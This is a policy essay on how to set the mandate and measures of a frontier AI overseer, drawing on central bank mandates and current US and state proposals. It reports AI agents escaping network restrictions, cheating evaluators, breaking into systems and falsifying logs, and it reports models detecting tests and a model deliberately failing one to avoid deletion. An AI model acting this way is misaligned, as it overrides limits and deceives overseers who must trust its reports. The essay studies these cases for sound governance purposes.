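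On this theory, publicity makes the power safe, since the Gazette notice and the vote in Parliament account for much of the political damage a government suffers by using it. The theory is hard to test because it predicts that governments will never use the power, as the bank always gives way just enough. The record would look the same if no minister ever dared to use it. The political damage also varies. A government with a big majority and a friendly press suffers less than Lohmann's fixed penalty suggests, and a bank that misjudges the damage will either give way too early or provoke an order.

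### The order New Zealand did not make

When New Zealand's new government set out to remove the employment goal in 2023, officials considered a section 125 order that would suspend it for up to a year, but the Treasury advised against it. Commercial bankers and the Reserve Bank had indicated that financial markets might react badly. An order would remind investors of the limits of the Bank's independence and could set a precedent for easily overriding its objectives. Many foreign investors didn't know the law well, so the government would struggle to explain what it was doing. The government would also have to act again when the order expired.

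The proposed order would have made the Bank concentrate more on inflation, which investors normally like. The Treasury still expected it to alarm them, so investors seem to react to the override itself as well as to the direction of the policy change. This supports Lohmann's assumption that a public override is damaging.

But the government had an easier option and amended the Act instead. The Treasury thought this permanent change would do less harm to confidence than a temporary order, partly because the governing parties had promised it before the election. The new remit that the Treasury preferred was another way to avoid using the override. Making an override unattractive restrains a government only if its other options are unattractive too, and in New Zealand they often aren't, because Parliament has a single chamber and can pass a bill in days.

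The Treasury wanted to keep section 125 for times when the two goals conflict for long periods, such as stagflation, when inflation and unemployment are both high. Now that the law sets a single goal, a minister could instead use the section to add employment to the Bank's objectives for a year and set out in the remit how to weigh it against inflation. Few central bank laws let an elected politician openly set the weight given to jobs, and here the government would have to suspend the ordinary mandate to do it.

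## How wide an AI overseer's mandate should be

Supporters of an AI overseer, a body that could test, delay or set conditions on the most advanced AI systems, have argued more about which regulator to copy than about what the overseer would be for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared plans that the heads of three leading AI companies published within about five weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, able to block a model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted to copy FINRA, the industry-funded private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

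The Federal Reserve is rarely proposed as a model for AI oversight. One exception is Marketplace's short radio item *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023), which described how central banks around the world see a crisis in similar terms and respond using shared expertise. It did not suggest a goal for the AI version. In 2026 people mention the Fed mainly because of its legal protection. Since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and the Fed is the only clear exception. An American AI overseer will therefore probably answer to the president, unless Congress places it outside the government. Its mandate would have to provide some of the protection that fixed terms give the Fed.

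### What the overseer would be for

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an AI watchdog with a mostly technical remit. Companies would at first voluntarily share their frontier models, the most capable ones, up to 30 days before release. The watchdog would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis exempted smaller models from startups and universities, and left the question of how people will make a living to society. He hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

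The remit is looser than the list of tests suggests. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models it covers, revise its tests perhaps every quarter, and adapt to the biggest risks as they emerged. If the situation were serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the companies, though Hassabis does not say who would make that judgment. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the body would have a good deal of goal independence, because it would choose both which risks to address and what counts as passing.

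Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but the story said it was unclear what it would test for. A White House official said the administration was considering several proposals to cement the American lead in AI and strengthen cybersecurity. The official did not rank these two goals, which can conflict because a security review that delays an American model helps its Chinese rivals.

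The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory body, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two weeks later the White House published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force then began work on a 120-day timetable and told the companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs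 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures, but no law specifies what those procedures should achieve.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) called for a five-member commission that could make rules, demand reports from companies, fine them and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". None of his sixteen notes states the commission's objective. The omission is understandable in notes he calls preliminary, but it would matter in a statute. He also suggests that the commission report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation. If Congress gave the commission powers but no objective, its members would in effect write their own mandate in that report.

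Members of Congress have gone further towards a legal mandate. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

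Two other plans are more explicit about scope. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework confines safety to a few catastrophic risks, according to Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, wants the law itself to list the subjects the private regulator would cover.

| Proposal | What the body would guard against | Could anyone block a model? |
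|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities, and deception | Not at first, but later models would have to pass |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI that improves itself, and loss of human control | No |
| Thomas | Catastrophic risks listed in the statute | Yes |
| Sunstein | Not stated | Through emergency orders, and perhaps licences |
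| SAFE AI Act | Models that fail government safety standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Yes |

### Why keep the list short

One argument for a narrow remit is that few people can do the testing. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year and every review takes 30 days, so two or three models are under review at any time. If the overseer has 60 engineers, each model gets about 24 of them. That allows eight engineers per risk if the overseer tests for three risks, but only three per subject if it covers eight subjects, including privacy, fraud and jobs.

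Hiring enough engineers for a wider mandate would be harder than paying them, because most people with the right skills already work for the AI companies. Thomas puts the yearly cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. Keeping eight people on each of eight subjects would take about 160 engineers, or about $160 million a year, which the industry could afford if it funded the overseer.

Each extra subject also makes it harder for an overseer to finish testing on time. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a company may release its model if the government's testers miss their deadline. Under that rule, an overseer with a long list of subjects might let through more untested models than one with a short list.

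The argument about politics matters more now that the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, and the government later lifted the restrictions after informal talks. If a president were angry about how a company's chatbot answered questions on an election, the head of an overseer meant to prevent harm to society could delay the company's next model and call it a safety decision, while the head of one meant to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons would need a test result to justify the delay.

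But a short list restrains officials only if someone else can check their findings. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the tests will produce findings that are themselves national security secrets. A judge who cannot see the evidence has to trust the officials' claim of "cyber risk", and a narrow mandate then offers little more protection than a broad one. Thomas wants courts to hear disputes over the supervising agency's rules, and wants the agency to be allowed to edit the private regulator's rules only on subjects that the law lists. Those measures would help more with rules than with a secret finding about a single model.

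Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, uses the history of securities regulation to warn about AI regulators with broad mandates. After Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the stock exchanges largely governed themselves. The government held its power in reserve, which the SEC's chairman compared to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress widened the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had fallen short, and federal officials came to control much of what the private bodies did. Frazier expects federal officials to take similar control of an AI regulator with a broad mandate, because a body that can decide which companies may compete will attract close supervision. He is mostly worried about a body that writes standards, investigates, judges and punishes, rather than one with many aims. But a body with more aims would probably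 need more of these functions.

His remedy is a separate private body for each risk. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them. Having one body per goal is close to Tinbergen's rule, and each body would be easier to judge. But it risks repeating the gap in bank supervision before 2008, when nobody watched the whole system. A model might give only moderate help with breaking into a laboratory's computers and moderate help with handling a pathogen. Both bodies could pass it, although one person could use the two abilities together. There is also no obvious existing department to oversee the risk of losing human control over a model.

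### Jobs, privacy and inequality

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy give the main argument for a broader remit. They expect the public to distrust a body that "measures only what companies and security agencies fear" while nobody examines the public's worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. An overseer most needs public trust when it delays a popular product or approves a frightening one, sometimes on evidence it cannot publish.

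Khan adds that a narrow definition of safety suits the companies. The blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and harm to consumers, which account for most of the everyday regulatory costs of selling AI products. Khan accepts that the definition is defensible, because it covers the areas with the worst outcomes, and that fewer subjects are easier to administer. But because OpenAI benefits from the definition, legislators have reason to check who will handle the subjects it leaves out.

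How wide a federal overseer's mandate should be depends heavily on whether the federal law displaces state laws. A narrow mandate leaves fewer gaps if states keep their powers. OpenAI's blueprint would override the states on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that courts might spend years interpreting. If judges read it broadly, a state could lose its power to act on a harm that the federal overseer has no authority to consider.

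Some groups that care about the wider harms seem to accept that bargain. In September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in writing to the Senate to ask for mandatory safety standards, mainly because of catastrophic risk. They called these demands a minimum, left child safety rules for chatbots to further measures, and insisted that states keep the right to add their own rules. The letter is only modest evidence about public trust, because campaigners may ask first for what they think the Senate will pass.

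The experience of central banks gives mixed support to the argument about trust. Central banks lost trust after 2021 mainly because they failed at their primary task. An AI overseer would likewise lose public trust if it let through a model that then helped someone shut down a power grid, however much it had written about inequality. But an overseer may go years without such a visible test, and until then the public would have little to judge it by except whether it dealt with things they noticed.

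Tinbergen's rule creates a bigger difficulty for a broad mandate. An overseer's main tool is to allow, delay or block a model, and one decision cannot serve both biosecurity and employment. Suppose a model passes every safety test but might replace 200,000 call-centre workers. An overseer with jobs in its mandate would need to know how many lost jobs justify a month's delay, and legislators would be leaving it to choose the equivalent of λ. A delay would also do little for the workers, who would lose their jobs a month later. Taxes, retraining and unemployment benefits would do more, and only legislators can authorise them.

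Harm to privacy often comes from how people use a model. Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of its own AI and has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Stavros Gadinis, 2026). The company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Testing the model before release would not have settled that case, because the same software might be harmless on a phone.

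These difficulties concern the power to block, whereas Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy complain that the public's concerns would go "unexamined". The law could let an overseer study jobs and privacy and publish its findings, while allowing it to delay a model only for a short list of catastrophic risks. Lastra and Skinner drew a similar line for central banks and climate risk. The arrangement would not satisfy people who want the government to stop AI from replacing workers, but it would give legislators the evidence.

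Legislators could instead rank the goals, with catastrophic risk first and other aims subject to it. Britain's Financial Policy Committee has a ranked mandate, and chancellors have used its secondary goal to press it to support growth. American legislators would probably add the goal of staying ahead of China, which the White House already has. The choice of secondary goals matters more than their number, because a goal like that would push an overseer towards approving models, while one about jobs or privacy would push it against approving them.

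### Abuse by insiders

An AI overseer could block a company's most valuable product, and it would see models that the public had never used. If its aim were as vague as "safe and beneficial AI", its officials could justify almost any use of this power and access. They could hold back one company while a favoured rival caught up, or reserve a powerful ability for the government and describe this as a precaution. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy fear that a body that handled its secrets badly could turn into an arm of the intelligence services, without the safeguards that apply to intelligence agencies.

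A short list has the opposite weakness, because it can leave out the people who control the models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, since the group would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers: AI systems that do an institution's work but are loyal only to its leader, secret loyalties hidden inside models, and sole access by a few people to the strongest AI abilities.

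Suppose a company has an unreleased model that is far better than any rival's at hacking, persuasion and planning, and its chief executive keeps it private and uses it to gain influence over politicians. Hassabis's review would never begin, because it comes shortly before a release. Thomas and the SAFE AI Act would both extend testing to models that a company uses only internally, but this model might well pass, because it refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, does not deceive its operator, and does what the chief executive asks. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. If that rule were carelessly written, it would give no protection, because the chief executive's own oversight would satisfy it.

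Legislators could deal with this by adding abuse by insiders, specifically defined, to the short list. They might forbid hidden instructions that make a model serve one person or group, and require that people outside the company know what its strongest internal model can do. The same rules would have to cover the overseer and the rest of the government, because Davidson and colleagues' argument applies to them too. The overseer would still have no general licence to protect democracy as its head understands it.

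No list of risks will include every danger, and Congress may be as slow to amend the list as it has been to amend the Fed's goals. New Zealand's override suggests letting the overseer act against an unlisted risk by publishing an order that lapses after a few months unless legislators approve it. Sunstein's emergency powers would work this way if the law added a time limit and required publication. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. The Secretary could therefore halt models before the rules on when to do so took effect.

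The president would be the hardest insider for an American overseer to restrain, because the president could dismiss its head for investigating an abuse the president wanted left alone. Gadinis favours a private standard-setter like the one for international accounting, where public regulators can only veto appointments to the board. Thomas would give the power to a private non-profit board. Only the board could remove its members, and independent members would outnumber the industry's by two or three. But a government agency would still approve the board's rules and could veto new members. Every new independent member would also need the support of most of the industry's representatives, so the companies would have a say in who investigates them.

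## What an AI overseer could be measured on

The British Chancellor sets the Bank of England a 2 percent inflation target, and anyone can check each month how close inflation is to it. Legislators who tell an AI overseer to prevent catastrophes cannot set a comparable figure. Financial stability committees have had the same problem since 2008, and have mostly dealt with it by publishing reports and asking people to trust their judgement. That may not be enough for an AI overseer that can hold back a company's most valuable product.

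To do the job of the inflation rate, a measure would have to pass five tests:

- Someone measures it often enough to reveal a mistake within months.
- That person or body does not work for the overseer.
- The overseer can change it by using its own powers.
- Neither the overseer nor the companies can easily improve the figure without improving anything else.
- It is close to what the public cares about.

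Inflation passes these tests fairly well for a central bank, although interest rates take a year or two to affect it. The table compares inflation with five possible measures for an AI overseer. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Measured often | Measured by someone else | Moved by the overseer | Hard to game | Close to what people care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (for a central bank) | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly | Mostly | Yes |
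| Counted harms and incidents | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe | Only as an estimate | Possibly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Results of model tests | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Process, such as reviews finished on time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Custody of the overseer's powers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

### Counting harms and incidents

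California and New York have already defined the harms an overseer could count. *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definition.

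Both laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, which come in four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

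| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A recent case shows how little these definitions might cover. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well under $1 billion, only the deception category could cover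 this. Lawyers could argue over whether a cybersecurity test counts as one designed to provoke deception, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Earlier drafts of both laws were broader. California legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a State Assembly analysis. An earlier New York State Senate text also covered near misses, which it described as incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York's new oversight office can still add reporting requirements by rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

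Near misses would make a better measure because there are more of them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four cases, about one in 35,000, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An overseer could track that rate from year to year. But Anthropic found the cases only because it searched for them, so an overseer that wanted a low count would have a reason not to order such searches.

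The count can also rise when safety improves. Suppose ten incidents happen in a year and companies report five. The next year the overseer enforces the rules more strictly, so only eight happen and companies report seven of them. The published figure rises from five to seven although the public is safer, and an overseer that enforced the rules less would look better.

Outsiders will see little of the count in any case. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California's emergency office may share them with legislators and the governor, but those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The yearly summaries will be anonymous and combine all companies. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, they will be hard to describe without identifying the company involved, so the summaries may contain little.

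### A ceiling on the yearly chance of catastrophe

Regulators in other dangerous industries set numerical limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. American aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

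Regulators can't check such figures by waiting for accidents. By the same arithmetic as for banking crises, ruling out a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe with 95 percent confidence takes 299 years without one, and ruling out a 1 in 10,000 chance takes about 30,000. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to count. Suppose a plant has three cooling pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables every pump, such as a flood, all three fail about once in a thousand attempts. Much of the engineers' work is therefore looking for shared causes.

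Nobody can do this calculation for AI yet. A company may rely on its model to refuse a dangerous request, on a second model to flag the failure if it doesn't, and on an employee to read the alert. An attacker will look for a trick that gets past all three, and nobody has good figures for how often such a trick would work.

Companies have mostly set another kind of limit, the capability threshold. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that set these thresholds, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to act, for example by pausing its release or tightening security. Companies use what a model can do in these frameworks as a stand-in for how likely it is to cause harm.

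Many companies also look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. Measuring risk this way can let it build up without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose each company may release a model if it adds no more than half a percentage point to a beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen, compared with the models already on sale. Six successive releases could raise that chance by three points while every company stayed within its limit.

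A remit could still set a ceiling on risk and have outsiders estimate it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its worked example, 18 months of AI development at full speed carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the system cuts this to about 40 percent. These figures are judgements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that if the chance at full speed is 25 percent, the same system leaves a risk of 10 percent. A government with a 20 percent ceiling would therefore pass or fail the system depending on a starting figure that nobody can measure.

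Experts disagree widely about that figure. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, as putting the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, or more than 1 percent a year if spread evenly. If three assessors put a company's yearly risk at 0.2, 1 and 8 percent and the ceiling were 2 percent, the company would fail if the remit used the average estimate, about 3 percent, but pass if it used the median, 1 percent. Companies could also look for optimistic assessors if they chose and paid them. Three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations compare this arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid for the ratings.

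Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that this fails if an accident could end human life, because the severity is in effect infinite, so the calculated risk is infinite too, however small the probability. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, a company has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. This duty is sensible, but it requires someone to judge the company's conduct and does not produce a number.

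### Results of model tests

Test results can come out as often as inflation figures, and outsiders can produce them. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An overseer could raise that time further by refusing to approve models that testers jailbreak quickly.

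Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations think there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Once every model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Companies also keep changing a model after its release, so a result from March may be out of date by June. A company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, as Goodhart's law would predict.

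Models have also become good at noticing when they are being tested. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for the previous version. It revealed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports these figures and describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately failed it to avoid deletion. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive might behave well in tests and differently in use, and that this will become harder to detect as models improve. In December the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

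Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency. A test reveals the tendency 90 percent of the time if the model doesn't notice it is being tested, and never if it does.

| How often a dangerous model notices the test | Chance that the test reveals the danger | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 percent | 1 percent |
| 80 percent of the time | 18 percent | 8 percent |
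| Always | 0 percent | 10 percent |

If the chance that a model is dangerous is 10 percent before a test, and models notice 80 percent of tests, a pass lowers that chance only to 8 percent. The example is pessimistic, because a model that notices a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. More tests would help. Ten different scenarios would reveal the danger 86 percent of the time if the model's chance of noticing each one didn't depend on whether it noticed the others. It probably does, since a model that recognises one artificial scenario is likely to recognise the next.

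Test results are useful evidence about a model, especially when testers find something wrong, but they would be a poor target for the overseer. If legislators judged the overseer by how many models passed, it would have a reason to prefer tests that models can recognise.

### Deadlines and clocks

An overseer's actions are much easier to measure than the harms it prevents. An auditor can count how many models the overseer reviewed before release, how long the reviews took, and how many serious problems the companies have yet to fix.

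Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to publish how long each new generation of its models takes to build and to check. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Check time is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents were set in advance. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and one team needs three months to review each. By the end of the year, the company has finished six models and the team has reviewed three.

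Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about what they call review debt, which grows when a company trains or releases its next model before anyone has dealt with the serious doubts about the last one. They do not think checking must always be faster than building, but they want each company to publish in advance what it must finish before it takes the next step. An independent supervisor would eventually time both the building and the review, because a company could report that building started later than it did or declare a review finished early.

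As a third measure, an overseer could publish the time between the first sign of each incident and a full assessment of it. In the OpenAI incident, engineers at the company saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

An overseer can score perfectly on process measures and still be useless, because it can finish shallow reviews on time. Counting the models it blocks doesn't help much, since a high count may mean either that the overseer is alert or that companies with weak checks of their own are sending it dangerous models. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, but a company could inflate that figure by submitting a reckless plan and then backing down when challenged.

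Process figures would probably not have predicted the failure of Credit Suisse. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers against it, but never the strongest one. Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Measures borrowed from bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the rules that regulators wrote for banks after 2008. Its proposal covers models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones on sale, and gives each model three scores.

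Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

score = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

The scores for autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to break the model, with less weight given to testers who are not independent or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that scores high on autonomy and reach, or low on either of the other two measures, needs a larger buffer of safeguards, such as extra audits and a slower rollout, just as a bank with riskier loans needs more capital.

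The weights could change the results a lot. In Mehta's provisional figures, an hour of testing counts in full if the tester can see inside the model, but as only a fifth of an hour if the tester can just type in questions. An outside team that spends 1,000 hours typing in questions therefore adds 200 hours to the total. If employees get half weight because they are less independent, company staff who spend 1,000 hours testing with full access add 500. A company could raise its score by restricting outsiders' access and doing more testing itself.

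The most useful of Mehta's ideas for a remit is an index of how fast the leading companies' combined Compute-at-Risk is growing. Bank regulators use a similar guide when they set the countercyclical buffer: how far credit relative to GDP is from its usual level. They can depart from it but have to explain why in public. An AI overseer with such an index would have to make and defend a decision even in a year without incidents.

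The index scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader, so these scores would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous in a year. A macroprudential measure should detect that kind of industry-wide change. Mehta adds two faster inputs, based on dangerous abilities and on progress in standard tests, which would partly make up for this weakness.

Mehta also expects companies to game the scores, as banks did. Banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, but the latest international rules limit how much this can lower the figure. If the standard method gives £100 billion and a bank's own model gives £60 billion, the bank has to use at least £72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring AI models and wants companies to publish both the standard score and their own.

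Mehta has not yet tried these risk scores on any company, and accepts that they are estimates built on other estimates and might give false assurance. The comparison with banking also fails when buffers turn out to be too small. A central bank can then lend to the banks in trouble, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that is out of control.

### Custody of the overseer's own powers

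Mehta lists ways a government might abuse an overseer's access and powers. The government could spy on companies under cover of safety reporting, force them to cooperate with intelligence services, demand secret back doors into their models, or punish those that fall out of political favour. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review of major decisions, and a clause that ends the overseer's powers unless the legislature renews them.

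A custody measure would count the times anyone opened a company's model, read a secret finding, ordered a delay or otherwise used the overseer's powers without permission or without a record. The target would be zero. The overseer controls almost everything that affects this figure, so the measure is fairer than a count of incidents.

A count based on the overseer's log misses any use that was not recorded. Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule for AI agents is that the system watching an agent should write the log, never the agent itself. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified their own logs. The same rule would suit officials. Inspectors can check the log against the companies' records. If a company's computers show that officials opened its model 412 times and the overseer's log shows 409, an inspector can ask about the three missing visits. Inspectors can also test the log by secretly making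 50 unauthorised attempts. If the log catches 45, it probably misses about one real breach in ten.

A custody measure would not catch an official who has the authority to delay a model and does so to help a rival company, because the order would be in the log. The inspector could catch this only if every entry also had to include a reason and the evidence for it.

### An illustrative remit

The remit below is an invented example that uses California's definition for the goal, a process measure for the target, and a custody measure as one of the triggers for a public letter.

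| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | The overseer's one goal is to reduce the risk that a frontier model contributes to a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it. |
| 2. Measure | The measure is the number of frontier models that companies are using or selling before the overseer has finished its review, or while a serious finding is unresolved. The target is zero at the end of each month. |
| 3. Who measures | An inspector, whom the legislature appoints for one fixed term and pays from taxes, keeps the clocks and logs. The inspector publishes the figure monthly, along with the average time that companies wait for a review. Each year the inspector repeats one review in ten, using different tests. |
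| 4. Public letter | The head of the overseer must write to the legislature within 14 days if the figure goes above two, if a repeated review finds a serious danger that the overseer missed, or if the inspector finds any unlogged use of the overseer's powers. The letter must give a cause, a date for returning to target and the risk accepted until then. A legislative committee must reply in public within 30 days and accept or reject the date. |
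| 5. Override | The government may suspend the target or add a goal by published order. The order may not single out a company or a model. It lapses after 28 days unless the legislature approves it, and after three months in any case. |

Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, or 2.5 a month in total, and the overseer can review only two a month. If it lets the rest go ahead unreviewed, their number grows by half a model each month and passes two in the fifth month, so the head has to write a letter. If it makes companies wait instead, no model goes ahead unreviewed, but by the end of the year six models are in the queue and the newest faces a wait of about three months. An overseer can always hit this target by delaying everything, which is why clause 3 makes the inspector publish the waiting time.

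The remit would fail most seriously if a dangerous model passed its review, and the inspector's repeat reviews are weak protection against this. If the overseer wrongly passed three of the 30 models in a year and the inspector repeated three reviews at random, the inspector would have only a 28 percent chance of picking any of the wrongly passed models. Even if it did, its tests might miss the danger if the model recognised them. The figure could be zero every month until a catastrophe happened.

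The overseer also decides which findings are serious, so it could keep the figure it is measured on low by calling a problem minor. Companies might describe a new model as an update to an old one. Under SB 53, each large company explains in its own published framework how it decides when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures.

California's definition also has gaps. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Clause 1 would not cover a chief executive who used a private model to gain political power without killing anyone or destroying property, unless legislators added abuse by insiders to the goal.

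Clause 5 makes it awkward for a government to interfere in public, but the government could still cut the overseer's budget until reviews took so long that companies persuaded the legislature to drop the target. In the United States, a president who wanted a particular model released could dismiss the head of the overseer and appoint someone who would approve it.
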